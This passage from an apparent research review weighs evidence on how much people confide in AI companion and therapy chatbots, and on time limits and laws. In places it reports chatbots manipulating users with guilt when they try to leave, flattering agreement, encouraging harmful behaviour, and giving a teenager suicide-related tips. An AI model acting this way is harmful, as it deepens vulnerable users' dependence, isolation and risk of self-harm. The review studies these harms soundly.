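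Treatment trials also measure progress and have an end date, though these often come from the researchers rather than the chatbot. Therabot's users answered questionnaires at four and eight weeks, but they could keep talking to it after the prompts stopped. Jacobson was surprised that people treated it almost like a friend. Treatment chatbots and companion chatbots may therefore differ less in how people use them than in how they are designed. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes Heinz's team as saying that companion chatbots can be highly engaging but are neither trained nor evaluated to treat clinical symptoms.

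*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether the structure matters. The study followed 147 adults for three weeks. One group was asked to have nine sessions with ChatMind, an app that identifies a problem and guides the person towards a small step they can take. Another was asked to have nine conversations with plain ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third had no chatbot.

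Depression fell more in both chatbot groups than in the third group, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two was 0.03 (plausible range −0.39 to 0.46). More than a third of participants did not complete the final survey, so the trial could easily have missed a useful advantage for either chatbot. The ChatGPT group also had a schedule, an end date and instructions to talk as if to a therapy chatbot. Both groups therefore had the other features that might matter, and comparing them tested only ChatMind's way of running a conversation.

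Adding structure to a chatbot doesn't consistently affect whether people keep using it. In Kuta's trial, 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, perhaps partly because ChatMind required a promotional code. In *GenAI-DBT*, a pilot with 45 students by Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), adherence was higher for a chatbot that taught skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (71%) than for a general chatbot (42%). The pilot was too small to show whether the skills chatbot worked as a treatment.

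Limbic's trial provides weak evidence in favour of structure. App users who completed more guided sessions, in which the chatbot explores a problem and then leads the user to a suitable exercise, improved more in anxiety and daily functioning. The number of messages they sent in open-ended chat was not significantly linked to any outcome. However, people chose which features to use, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for chance findings.

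None of these trials randomly assigned people to use the same chatbot with or without exercises, a display of their progress or a set end date. The end date may matter most to the question of unlimited access, and it has the least evidence. National Elf Service's *Engagement with digital mental health interventions remains poorly understood* reports that a 2025 expert consensus saw a need to design programmes that people stop using once they reach their goals. The experts also listed, as one of the field's main problems, the lack of evidence on whether more engagement improves outcomes.

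## Studies that followed AI companion users over months

Most of the AI experiments described so far lasted one to twelve weeks. No published trial has assigned people to confide in an AI every night for a year, but some people do this by choice. Researchers have begun to survey such users and follow up months later.

### A year with Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners and mentors. About 12 months later, 439 of them answered a second survey. At the start, everyone had used the app for more than a month, and half for more than a year, so the study leaves out people who quickly gave it up.

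The researchers measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed about themselves. They measured intensity by how far chatbots had become part of everyday life rather than by hours or sessions, so the study provides little evidence about dose.

People who used chatbots more intensively in the first survey tended to do so in the second. Someone one standard deviation above average in the first was, on average, 0.43 standard deviations above average in the second. More intensive users also later sought more companionship and disclosed more. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217, so some people seem to start confiding in an AI without having planned to. But 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether, which makes it hard to believe that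 these apps trap most of their users.

Early use had no clear direct link with well-being a year later, once the researchers took account of well-being at the start and of later use. They did find a small indirect link, which they calculated by multiplying two others:

indirect link = (early use → later use) × (later use → later well-being)

The indirect link for intensity was −0.03. Its first part was 0.43, so the second must be about −0.07. The indirect links for companionship and self-disclosure were both −0.02. If scores on a well-being questionnaire had a standard deviation of 10 points, someone whose initial intensity was one standard deviation above average would finish about 0.3 points lower through the indirect link.

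No individual would notice a change of 0.3 points, but an average change this small could hide a serious problem in a few people. If 5% of users got worse by 0.6 standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would also fall by 0.03 standard deviations.

Even this small link may not be an effect of the app, because the second survey measured use and well-being at the same time. A person who had a miserable spring could have talked to chatbots more because of it.

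The study also lost nearly two-thirds of its participants, mostly because about 60% of the original group had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Most of those who remained answered the second survey. But heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for this. Average life satisfaction was lower in the second survey (4.41, compared with 4.99 in the first), but the study had no comparison group of people who didn't use the app, so we can't attribute the difference to Character.AI.

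### Whether the AI took the place of people

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether chatbot use displaces time with other people. At follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying these two links gives another indirect link between chatbot use and well-being, of about −0.02.

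The difficulty is that the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey. Here are three imaginary users who would give the same answers at follow-up:

| What happened | Weekly hours with people, a year ago | Now | Evenings a week with the AI, a year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI took the place of friends | 15 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Friends moved away, and the AI filled the gap | 15 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
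| The person always saw few people and used the AI a lot | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Only the first case is displacement. An earlier measure of time with people would have distinguished the third user from the other two, but not the first from the second, because their numbers are identical throughout. To tell those two apart, researchers would need to survey people often enough to see whether AI use or time with people changed first, or ask them what happened.

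Lower in-person contact also explains less of the link between chatbot use and well-being than the paper's summary suggests. The summary presents it as the main explanation, but for intensity of use, it accounted for between a quarter and a third of the link (−0.02). The other −0.06 remained after the researchers adjusted for in-person contact. This remaining link was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that doesn't mean in-person contact had explained it.

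The trial that took AI assistants away for two weeks provides better evidence for displacement. People saw others more during that time, though most of them had used AI for practical tasks. But a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England found that only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that nearly all of these students also got help from friends, family or professionals, although they may have turned to people less often than they otherwise would. About two-thirds still wanted more support.

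### Does loneliness lead to AI use, or AI use to loneliness?

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for 12 months. They asked how often people had used chatbots socially, for instance for regular conversation or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. With four surveys instead of two, they could examine whether social chatbot use predicted later isolation and whether isolation predicted later use.

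Isolation and chatbot use each seemed to lead to the other. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people whose use had increased felt more isolated four months after that. A lonely person may turn to an AI, become a little lonelier and turn to it again. If so, the cycle was weak, since average social use did not change significantly over the year.

Folk and Dunn got a different result when they used a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that connection is a more stable trait, so chatbot use would be less likely to shift it within months. That explanation is reasonable, but so is chance, because the isolation measure was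 a single question and only one of the two measures in this exploratory study showed a harmful effect, and Folk and Dunn also urge caution.

Knowing whether chatbot use or loneliness came first helps, but it doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a breakup that leads someone to talk to an AI and also leaves them lonelier months later. Folk and Dunn asked about major events for this reason. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that breakups tended to come before a drop in social connection but not before a rise in chatbot use. That counts against breakups as the common cause, but not against slower changes such as a friendship fading.

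Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys. Only 26% to 30% used chatbots socially at any one time, so the findings about changing use depend on a minority of the sample. The evidence that lonely people seek out AI is fairly strong, since the pattern appeared on both measures, but the evidence that AI then makes them lonelier is weaker.

### What Replika users wrote before and after

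*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used years of Reddit posts to match people who had begun using AI companions with similar people who had not, then compared how the two groups' posts changed. For example, if posts about loneliness rose from 4 in 100 to 7 in 100 among users and from 4 to 5 among the others, the estimated effect would be 2 extra posts in 100. Subtracting the second group's change removes the effect of anything that affected everybody, such as a pandemic winter.

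The results were mixed. Users wrote more about emotions and relationships, but also used more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that interviewees often turned to a companion when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup.

Those interviews point to the weakness of the comparison, since matching people on their earlier posts can't account for a bereavement just before one of them downloaded Replika. People may also write more openly about loneliness once they find a forum where others do. Interviewees also described benefits, including emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations.

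### Telling an AI more about oneself

Research on self-disclosure has attracted the most alarming headlines, such as Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The study behind that headline, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users only once, so it can't show whether anyone's loneliness got worse.

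Overall, people who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being. But the 12% who named companionship as their main purpose had lower well-being than the rest, and the gap was wider among those who used chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot. The table gives well-being predicted from the paper's regression coefficients, compared with an average user who had another main purpose, in the regression's units. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above average.

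| | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By intensity of use** | | | |
| Other main purpose | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Companionship | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| **By self-disclosure** | | | |
| Other main purpose | −0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Companionship | +0.02 | −0.28 | −0.58 |

Among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, well-being was about the same however intensively they used them. The gap between them and people with other purposes, such as entertainment, widened with more intensive use only because intensive users in the second group were happier.

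Companionship users who disclosed a lot about themselves did report lower well-being than those who disclosed little. In human relationships, confiding tends to go with feeling better, so this result is striking for anyone who hopes the same is true of confiding in an AI.

A simple alternative explanation is that people with painful lives have more painful things to disclose. In chat histories from 237 participants, the most revealing conversations were largely about emotional distress (61%), suicidal thoughts (18%) and substance use (17.5%). The pattern also depends on about 133 people, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot.

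People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but the link between companionship use and lower well-being was about equally strong for people with small and large social networks. Companionship use therefore does not seem to have made up for having few friends, or to have harmed people with few friends more than others.

Zhang and colleagues also found that having a large social network was less strongly linked to well-being among intensive users, and they suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of friendship. The same coefficients could also mean that intensive use helps people with small networks more, since its positive link with well-being was stronger among them (0.36) than among people with large networks (0.14). We can't tell which reading is right from a survey taken once.

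### Users who seem to benefit

Many people feel cared for by an AI. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 American and British adults who used AI socially, three-quarters of whom used general assistants such as ChatGPT. They sorted people into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a useful object to those who had an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt more cared for and connected, and they did not need to believe the AI had a mind to feel this way.

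Loneliness, however, was only weakly linked to these groups. A person can feel cared for in one relationship and still be lonely in general. These users talked to their AI for an average of 5.5 hours a week, compared with the night-time worrier's 3.5. At this level of use, the survey found no sign that loneliness rises sharply, as critics fear, or that a close bond cures it. The sample would not have included people who had a bad experience and left.

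An experiment that Dunn worked on found a more solid benefit. Participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have, then half prepared for it with an AI while the others talked to an AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation, the Association for Psychological Science reports. This is close to the secure base of attachment theory, since the AI helped people do something they might otherwise have avoided. But they used the AI for a particular task with an obvious end, so the experiment provides little evidence about open-ended companionship.

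Other research finds gains and losses in the same people. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes a paper in *Psychology & Marketing* that found both effects. If both effects are real, a study that measures only mood will make AI companions look better than one that measures only friendships.

### Early signs of problematic use

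*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes a large analysis of real ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 alongside the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. Emotional conversations were uncommon overall and concentrated in a small group of users, much as a few callers make most of the calls to crisis lines. The analysis is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI has since replaced those models and people's habits have had time to change. But such concentration means that a survey of a few hundred ordinary users may include hardly any of the people who confide most.

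In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) looked for warning signs of problematic use a year in advance. They contacted people from a 2024 experiment in which researchers had asked one group to talk to an AI about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while another group carried on as usual. A year later, 114 of the 149 participants answered questions about problematic use, such as preoccupation with AI or losing sleep over it.

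Few people reported problematic use. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. The two original groups did not differ reliably on any of eight outcomes, including problematic use and dependence. Without correction for multiple tests, the group asked to use AI would have counted as lonelier, but one such difference among eight outcomes could well be a false alarm. With so few people, the comparison could also easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation. Still, this is some of the only evidence on whether a period of assigned emotional use has lasting effects.

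People who were more strongly motivated to use AI in 2024, whatever their motive, had more problematic use in 2025. Suh and colleagues found that using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about three times as much of this link as how often people used it.

This fits the idea that dose alone is a poor guide to harm, but the measures partly overlap. The scale for problematic use was designed to cover turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, and people who do that will also say they use AI to manage their feelings. The researchers also left out the two original questions closest to dependence, on feeling anxious without access and on failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey covered them. People who dropped out were more likely to have had a mental health condition (74% against 47%), so the study probably lost some of those most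 at risk.

Nguyen and colleagues studied donated chats but did not follow users over time. They found behaviours related to overreliance in most conversations, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. No single behaviour reliably went with harm, and how behaviours combined with factors such as distress or a lack of other support mattered more. Calling the AI a friend is therefore a weak warning sign, but it is a stronger one if the user also stops seeing people and can't make decisions without the AI.

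### Is it addiction?

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 334 Reddit posts and comments. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, they propose that people can become addicted to escapist role-play, companionship, or endless questions and answers with chatbots. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, users said chatbots dominated their thoughts and that they had tried and failed to quit.

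These reports are worth taking seriously because failed attempts to quit are a sign of dependence. They show that some people have this problem, but not how common it is, because people who are happy using chatbots have little reason to post about quitting.

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* notes that chatbots share features with established behavioural addictions, including constant availability and rapid personal feedback. These features could make compulsive use easier, but many harmless things have them too, and most people who always have food at home don't eat compulsively.

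A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and others examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*). None of the studies established a distinct addiction, which would require evidence such as loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite real harm, and not just frequent use of a chatbot for comfort.

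The studies did not establish true attachment either. In attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, suffers when separated from it, and uses it as a secure base, which gives them the confidence to explore. Research on AI companions has found some of these signs, including grief when a companion's personality changes (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). But someone could feel that grief even if the AI had never made them braver in the rest of their life.

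The evidence in the review does not show that people are addicted or attached to an AI, but it does not rule this out. The review covered few studies, did not aim to be exhaustive and included robots as well as chatbots. The reviewers had also lost the records of their original search and had to check each study again.

Some of the dispute is about terminology. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, proposes another term, "AI attachment dysregulation", for people who cannot adapt when a particular AI relationship changes, but says it is not an established syndrome. A new label won't help much until researchers measure the same things. For users, it matters more whether they can stop when they want to and whether the habit harms their sleep, work or friendships. The word "addiction" also suggests abstinence as the remedy, which would be bad advice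 for a housebound person who is content with a daily chat.

### What a year of surveys adds to a four-week trial

Following users for a year lets researchers see what people do when nobody tells them how much to talk. This is how they found that a quarter of the returning Character.AI users had stopped using it, and that others who had started using it for fun had come to see it as a companion. A four-week trial would miss both changes, along with any harm that builds up as friends gradually stop calling.

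A randomised comparison, on the other hand, avoids the self-selection that affects every link between use and well-being in the year-long studies.

The two kinds of study conflict less than the headlines suggest. Links as small as the −0.03 in the Character.AI study are well within the range of effects that the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues could not rule out, although that trial varied the AI's manner and not how intensively people used it. A trial with two equal groups would need about 35,000 people to detect a difference of 0.03 reliably. A year-long survey of 35,000 users would measure the link just as precisely but wouldn't show whether the AI had caused it.

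## How far therapy findings apply to conversation with an AI

Nobody is likely to run a trial with 35,000 people soon, so much of the case for limiting AI confidants borrows from research on therapy. The borrowed argument goes like this:

- The benefit of therapeutic talk levels off.
- Talk beyond that point costs time or independence.
- Talk with an AI works like therapeutic talk.
- Therefore, unlimited talk with an AI will at some point stop helping, or do harm.

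Even if all the premises are true, they only support a conclusion about unlimited talk, and someone with the unlimited access that companies offer may talk for just ten minutes a week. Anyone arguing against unlimited access also has to show that people who can talk as much as they like will carry on past the point where it helps.

### Whether the benefit levels off

Clinic records and pooled trials of CBT both provide good evidence that patients improve quickly early in therapy and more slowly later. Neither shows that a fortieth session makes patients worse, so this slowing alone supports the claim that more therapy eventually stops helping, not that it does harm.

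The therapy curve also assumes that the benefit accumulates. Suppose twelve sessions of therapy lower a depression score by 10 points, and the score stays down. A thirteenth session would then add little. Now suppose an evening chat with an AI lowers a loneliness score by 5 points, but the score is back where it was by the next evening. The hundredth chat then helps as much as the first, and no number of chats is enough to keep the score down. De Freitas describes the relief from AI companions in roughly this way, as acute rather than durable. So the therapy curve may fit a chatbot that teaches skills but not one that mainly keeps people company.

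### What the extra conversation costs

Extra conversation takes time, but how much that matters depends on what the person would have done instead. Half an hour with an AI could replace a call to a sister or half an hour of scrolling.

The harm to independence is more contested. In *The hard problem of AI therapy*, Lipson (2026), a psychotherapist, imagines an anxious person who asks a chatbot whether they handled an email badly and feels better. Ten minutes later they ask whether the recipient is angry. The answers are all good, but the next day the person tolerates less uncertainty than before. Lipson offers this as an illustration and gives no data. It is another example of the reassurance cycle, so it is a reasonable prediction for people who already cope by seeking reassurance, and more of a guess for everyone else.

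A survey of people at higher risk suggests that frequent use isn't the main problem. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Just over half said an AI had at some point encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. These experiences were more common among people with recent suicidal thoughts or a hospital stay, but were hardly related to how often people used AI for support (a correlation of 0.07). This is a little surprising, since people who talk more have more chances to get a bad reply. With only 202 people, though, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.2.

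In the same survey, people relied on an AI more if it acted like a human therapist (0.33), promised confidentiality (0.28) or encouraged them to keep talking (0.24). The survey took place only once, so people who already relied on an AI may have led it to behave this way.

Some users stop when they have had enough. Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people for *Interpersonalized Affordances*. One had used a therapeutic chatbot every day for six months to analyse social situations, then deleted it after learning to do the analysis alone. This closely fits the good-enough level model, though nobody was there to suggest ending. Another interviewee's use "snowballed" from asking for a cookie recipe to relying on several chatbots for emotional support. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, one participant's conversations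 grew from about two hours to the whole day. These interviews show that both patterns occur, but not how common each is.

The premise therefore holds for time, but only sometimes for independence. It is most convincing when the user spends the extra conversation repeating a question that no answer can settle.

### Whether talk with an AI works like therapy

Applying therapy findings to conversation with an AI is this report's weakest premise, because people use AI in such different ways. Only 34% of Varadarajan and colleagues' participants wanted an AI to act like a therapist, but at least 70% of those at risk approved of individual things that therapists do, such as checking a belief against reality. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), people with experience of therapy found chatbots useful for everyday worries and for reframing intrusive thoughts, but did not see them as a replacement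 for a therapist.

Therapy also has a method and a goal, which much AI talk lacks. If therapy helps mainly because of its method, talk without one might stop helping sooner, or never produce lasting improvement. The goal matters because patient and therapist can tell when they have reached it. Some AI users bring their own goal. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees built a simulator to practise social situations, and one of Varadarajan's participants used AI to organise thoughts before therapy sessions. The therapy findings should apply better to these two than to someone who chats all evening for company.

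For that third person, a friend may be a better comparison than a therapist, and friendship has no recommended dose. One interviewee has coffee with an AI companion each morning, checks in around lunch and spends part of the evening with it, so it makes no sense to ask whether this person has exceeded 26 sessions.

But friendship has limits too, though nobody prescribes them. Friends go to sleep, have troubles of their own and get tired of hearing the same worry. One interviewee took recurring fears to an AI at two in the morning partly because the fears were too repetitive to bring to friends. A friend's impatience can be unkind, but a person can also learn from it that they have asked the same thing many times. Friends also need support in return, and the trial in which students texted either a chatbot or a stranger suggests that giving it may be part of what relieves loneliness. Comparing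 an AI to a friend instead of a therapist therefore removes the reason to count sessions, but it doesn't show that unlimited contact is harmless.

The comparison with a diary also works only when the value lies in what the user says and the AI's answer hardly matters. Each morning, the interviewee with the two o'clock fears talks through the day's plans with an AI and likens it to keeping a journal. Nobody would worry about that, and the person might get as much from it if the AI said nothing. That wouldn't be true of the night-time conversations, because a diary can't tell anyone that their heart is fine. A person who writes the question down still has to live with the uncertainty.

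### Fifteen hours of therapy and fifty-six hours of chat

Even where the comparison with therapy is fair, the amounts of contact are very different. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the few figures for heavy use, from 1,284 new users of the mental health app Ash. The table compares these figures with those from the trials by Kirk and colleagues and Fang and colleagues, the survey by Sahandi and Banks, and the three to five hours a week that Lipson gives for classical psychoanalysis.

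| Contact | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues' month of chats | 20 × 5 to 10 minutes | 1.7 to 3.3 hours |
| Fang and colleagues' average participant | 28 days × 5.32 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Fang and colleagues' heaviest user | 28 days × 27.65 minutes | 12.9 hours |
| A course of therapy | 20 × 45 minutes | 15 hours |
| The median Ash user | Recorded over 28 days | 39 hours |
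| Half an hour a day with an AI | 112 days × 30 minutes | 56 hours |
| Classical psychoanalysis | 16 weeks × 3 to 5 hours | 48 to 80 hours |
| Sahandi and Banks's average user | 16 weeks × 5.5 hours | 88 hours |

Someone who talks to an AI for half an hour a day matches the hours in the course of therapy after 30 days. After 39 days they pass 26 sessions, the top of the range that Robinson and colleagues found for common problems in routine care. Sahandi and Banks's users had known their AI companion for an average of 19 months. At 5.5 hours a week, that would come to about 450 hours, or 30 courses of therapy. The 5.5-hour average is probably well above what a typical user does, since the standard deviation was 7.5 hours, and some people talk far more.

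The two trials therefore cover only the first few hours of contact. They didn't find much average harm from the AI's manner or voice, but that isn't evidence that the fifty-sixth hour is either safe or harmful. The therapy curves don't settle the question, because they reveal little about doses this large. Psychoanalysis shows only that some people have long spent this many hours talking, on a schedule and with a trained listener.

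Ash's users provide some direct evidence at this level, and it appears encouraging. Over four weeks, their life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, they slept better, and they went from leaving home 4.8 days a week to 5.1. Users with more recorded minutes improved slightly more. Based on the published coefficient, doubling the minutes was associated with about 0.13 extra points of life satisfaction.

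This is weak evidence for several reasons. The study had no control group and included only people who were still answering questions in the app at week four. They joined between January and June, when many people go out more anyway. All four researchers had financial ties to Ash's maker. The statistical model used the logarithm of minutes, so its curve, like Howard's, can't rise at moderate use and then fall at very heavy use. The recorded 39 hours may also overstate how long users spent talking, since they sent about one message every three minutes on average.

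### Whether human limits are part of the treatment

Therapists limit their time partly because it costs money and they get tired, which wouldn't give an AI a reason to do the same. But several clinicians say the limits also help clients, and that reason could apply to an AI. Lipson argues that people need breaks to absorb and practise what they have learned, and that they make better use of a therapist's time when it is scarce. Catalyst Center, a therapy practice, says clients gradually learn to "hear" what their therapist would say at a difficult moment, and that they have less opportunity to learn this when support is always available.

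The point about practice is sound, but it supports gaps in general, not specifically the weekly gap Lipson admires. In the Dutch depression trial, patients with two sessions a week improved sooner than those with one and did about as well in the end. The claim about scarcity is weaker. Many of the British patients in the clinic records had free therapy from the National Health Service, and patients in those records recovered at a respectable rate. They still had to turn up at a set time, often for only six sessions, so perhaps a deadline matters more than a price.

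Lipson admits to having every incentive to reject AI therapists. Therapists need rest and income, so it is convenient for them to believe that limits on contact are therapeutic. Overstretched helplines likewise benefit from believing that limits help callers. These beliefs may still be right, but a trial would be better evidence than agreement among people who benefit from holding them.

### Professional views on constant availability

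The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) says chatbots may support therapy but should not replace a qualified professional. It objects more to what happens in the conversations than to the time spent on them. It warns that developers often build chatbots to hold attention and agree with users, which may reinforce unhealthy thoughts. Its signs of over-reliance include preferring the chatbot to people, hiding one's use and spending "excessive time" with it, which it does not quantify.

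In June 2026 the association published a guide for users that comes closer to a usable rule. In *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, the association says people should limit their use so that it doesn't interfere with sleep, hobbies, school, work or social life. Because this limit depends on the effects of use, it could allow a housebound person an hour a day but require the night-time worrier to stop after ten minutes. It would miss someone whose sleep and work are fine but who can no longer make a decision alone.

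The association also surveyed 1,242 psychologists. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% said patients were developing some dependency, and 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. A psychologist could report dependency after seeing it in one patient out of twenty, so the first figure doesn't mean that 36% of patients are dependent. About 6% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with a worrying case may have been more likely to reply.

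Other clinicians object that the conversation is too easy. Mitch Prinstein, an adviser to the association, told Scientific American that therapy involves "gentle friction" (*1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*). In *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), a therapist encourages clients to use chatbots to prepare for sessions or rehearse difficult conversations, but not to seek reassurance whenever they feel uncomfortable. These objections apply to an agreeable AI, and a more challenging one would address some of them while being just as available.

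Damage's *Mirroring and Pseudo-Empathy* (2025) says that round-the-clock access itself worsened dependency, delusion and isolation in two cases reported in the press, a teenager's suicide and a case of psychosis. These cases can't separate the effect of constant access from that of what the chatbot said.

The best argument for constant availability is that distress can occur at any hour. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees described waking at night unsure whether it was an asthma attack or an anxiety attack, with no friend or therapist to call. Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that late-night support might interrupt the cycle in which brooding disrupts sleep and poor sleep worsens mood. They present this as a hypothesis, and a chat that keeps the person awake could instead make the cycle worse.

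De Freitas would keep consistent availability, because dependable support lets a person form a secure attachment, but would remove features that make leaving hard. An audit that De Freitas cites found that all five AI companion platforms it examined used emotional manipulation when people tried to end a conversation, such as making them feel guilty for going. The distinction between availability and pressure to stay seems the most useful one in the debate, since an AI can offer the first without the second. It doesn't much help people who keep asking for reassurance because they are worried, though, since nobody is pressuring them to ask again.

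### When the alternative is no help

Many people who confide in an AI have no therapist, so comparing it with good therapy may be unfair. Lipson concedes that an AI may be slightly better than nothing for them, and 40% of the psychologists in the American Psychological Association's survey were optimistic that chatbots could help when no professional is available. The trials comparing treatment chatbots with waiting lists also support this view.

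It is unclear how many users are in this position. Of Varadarajan and colleagues' participants, 71% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, and only 15% had received no professional care in the past year. But people could qualify for the survey by having symptoms or treatment related to a diagnosed condition, so it was bound to include many patients. Of all participants, 16% said AI was their only support, and 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The argument that AI is better than nothing is a serious one for these people, but they are also the users for whom a harmful reply is most dangerous.

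The alternative to an AI is often a person the user has decided not to ask. The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62%), ahead of being unable to afford professional help (31%). Only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. One participant, who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's, feared that nobody would look after him if a professional had them admitted to hospital. That participant had good reason to stay quiet, but others may be misjudging their friends. Research that Varadarajan's team cites found that people underestimate how willing others are to help.

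Comparing AI access with no help also doesn't show how much use is best. Suppose someone with no therapist talks to an AI for 56 hours, and the first 15 hours lower their depression score by 5 points while the other 41 change nothing. They clearly did better than they would have with no help. But after 15 hours the choice was between continuing and stopping, and stopping would have saved 41 hours with the same result.

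### What carries over from human services

The warning about self-selection applies fully to conversation with an AI, because it concerns how people choose their dose rather than who is listening. The finding that people need very different amounts of help should also apply well, because it doesn't depend on the listener either.

The reassurance cycle also applies well to conversation with an AI. The cycle continues when people don't learn to cope without reassurance, and a good answer from an AI can prevent that learning as effectively as one from a spouse. The AI may even make the cycle worse, because it answers repeated questions without impatience. Diminishing returns probably apply to chatbots that teach a limited set of skills, since a person can learn each skill only once, but there is much less reason to expect them when people use a chatbot for company.

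Specific numbers from therapy research transfer badly to conversation with an AI. The range of 4 to 26 sessions refers to sessions of a known length, usually a week apart, while an AI user may have six short exchanges in a night. The trials of session frequency tested far fewer than forty contacts a week. Limits that helplines set because their lines are full don't apply to an AI that can talk with everyone at once.

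The most reassuring finding about human help, that people who can get it on request ask for surprisingly little, may also not apply well to AI. They may have held back partly because they didn't need more help and partly because they were reluctant to trouble another person. When Varadarajan and colleagues' participants said what they were avoiding by turning to an AI, they most often mentioned troubling another person.

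## Ways to manage availability, and the evidence for each

People hold back from asking others for help partly because they don't want to be a nuisance. An AI confidant removes that restraint, and companies and lawmakers have begun to introduce other restraints, such as daily time limits and pop-ups that suggest a break. Hardly anyone has tested these measures on people who confide in an AI, so most of the evidence comes from other settings.

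### Time limits and closed access

The simplest option is a hard limit, where the company ends the conversation after a set time or bars some people altogether. Most hard limits so far apply to children. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and capped their chats at two hours a day in the weeks before the change. China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, ban companies from offering minors a virtual partner or family member. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies must also give minors a special mode with time limits and parental controls.

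California will follow with Adam's Law, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law will impose time limits on minors and that OpenAI supports it.

Limits meant for children may also reach adults. Under Adam's Law, a company that lets children use its chatbot must either determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The law covers any chatbot that can sustain a relationship and meet a user's social needs, which probably includes some general assistants. If a company decides age checks are too much trouble, a time limit meant for teenagers could also apply to a housebound adult.

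There are reasons to treat children differently. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, reports that in a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, more than a fifth said they wanted to talk only to AI. This doesn't show that AI has replaced their friends, since a child might say so after a bad day at school and still see friends the next afternoon. But it does suggest that some children find AI easier company at an age when they are still learning to get on with people. Nearly all the trials described so far tested adults or university students, so they give no basis for choosing between a one-hour and a two-hour daily limit for a child.

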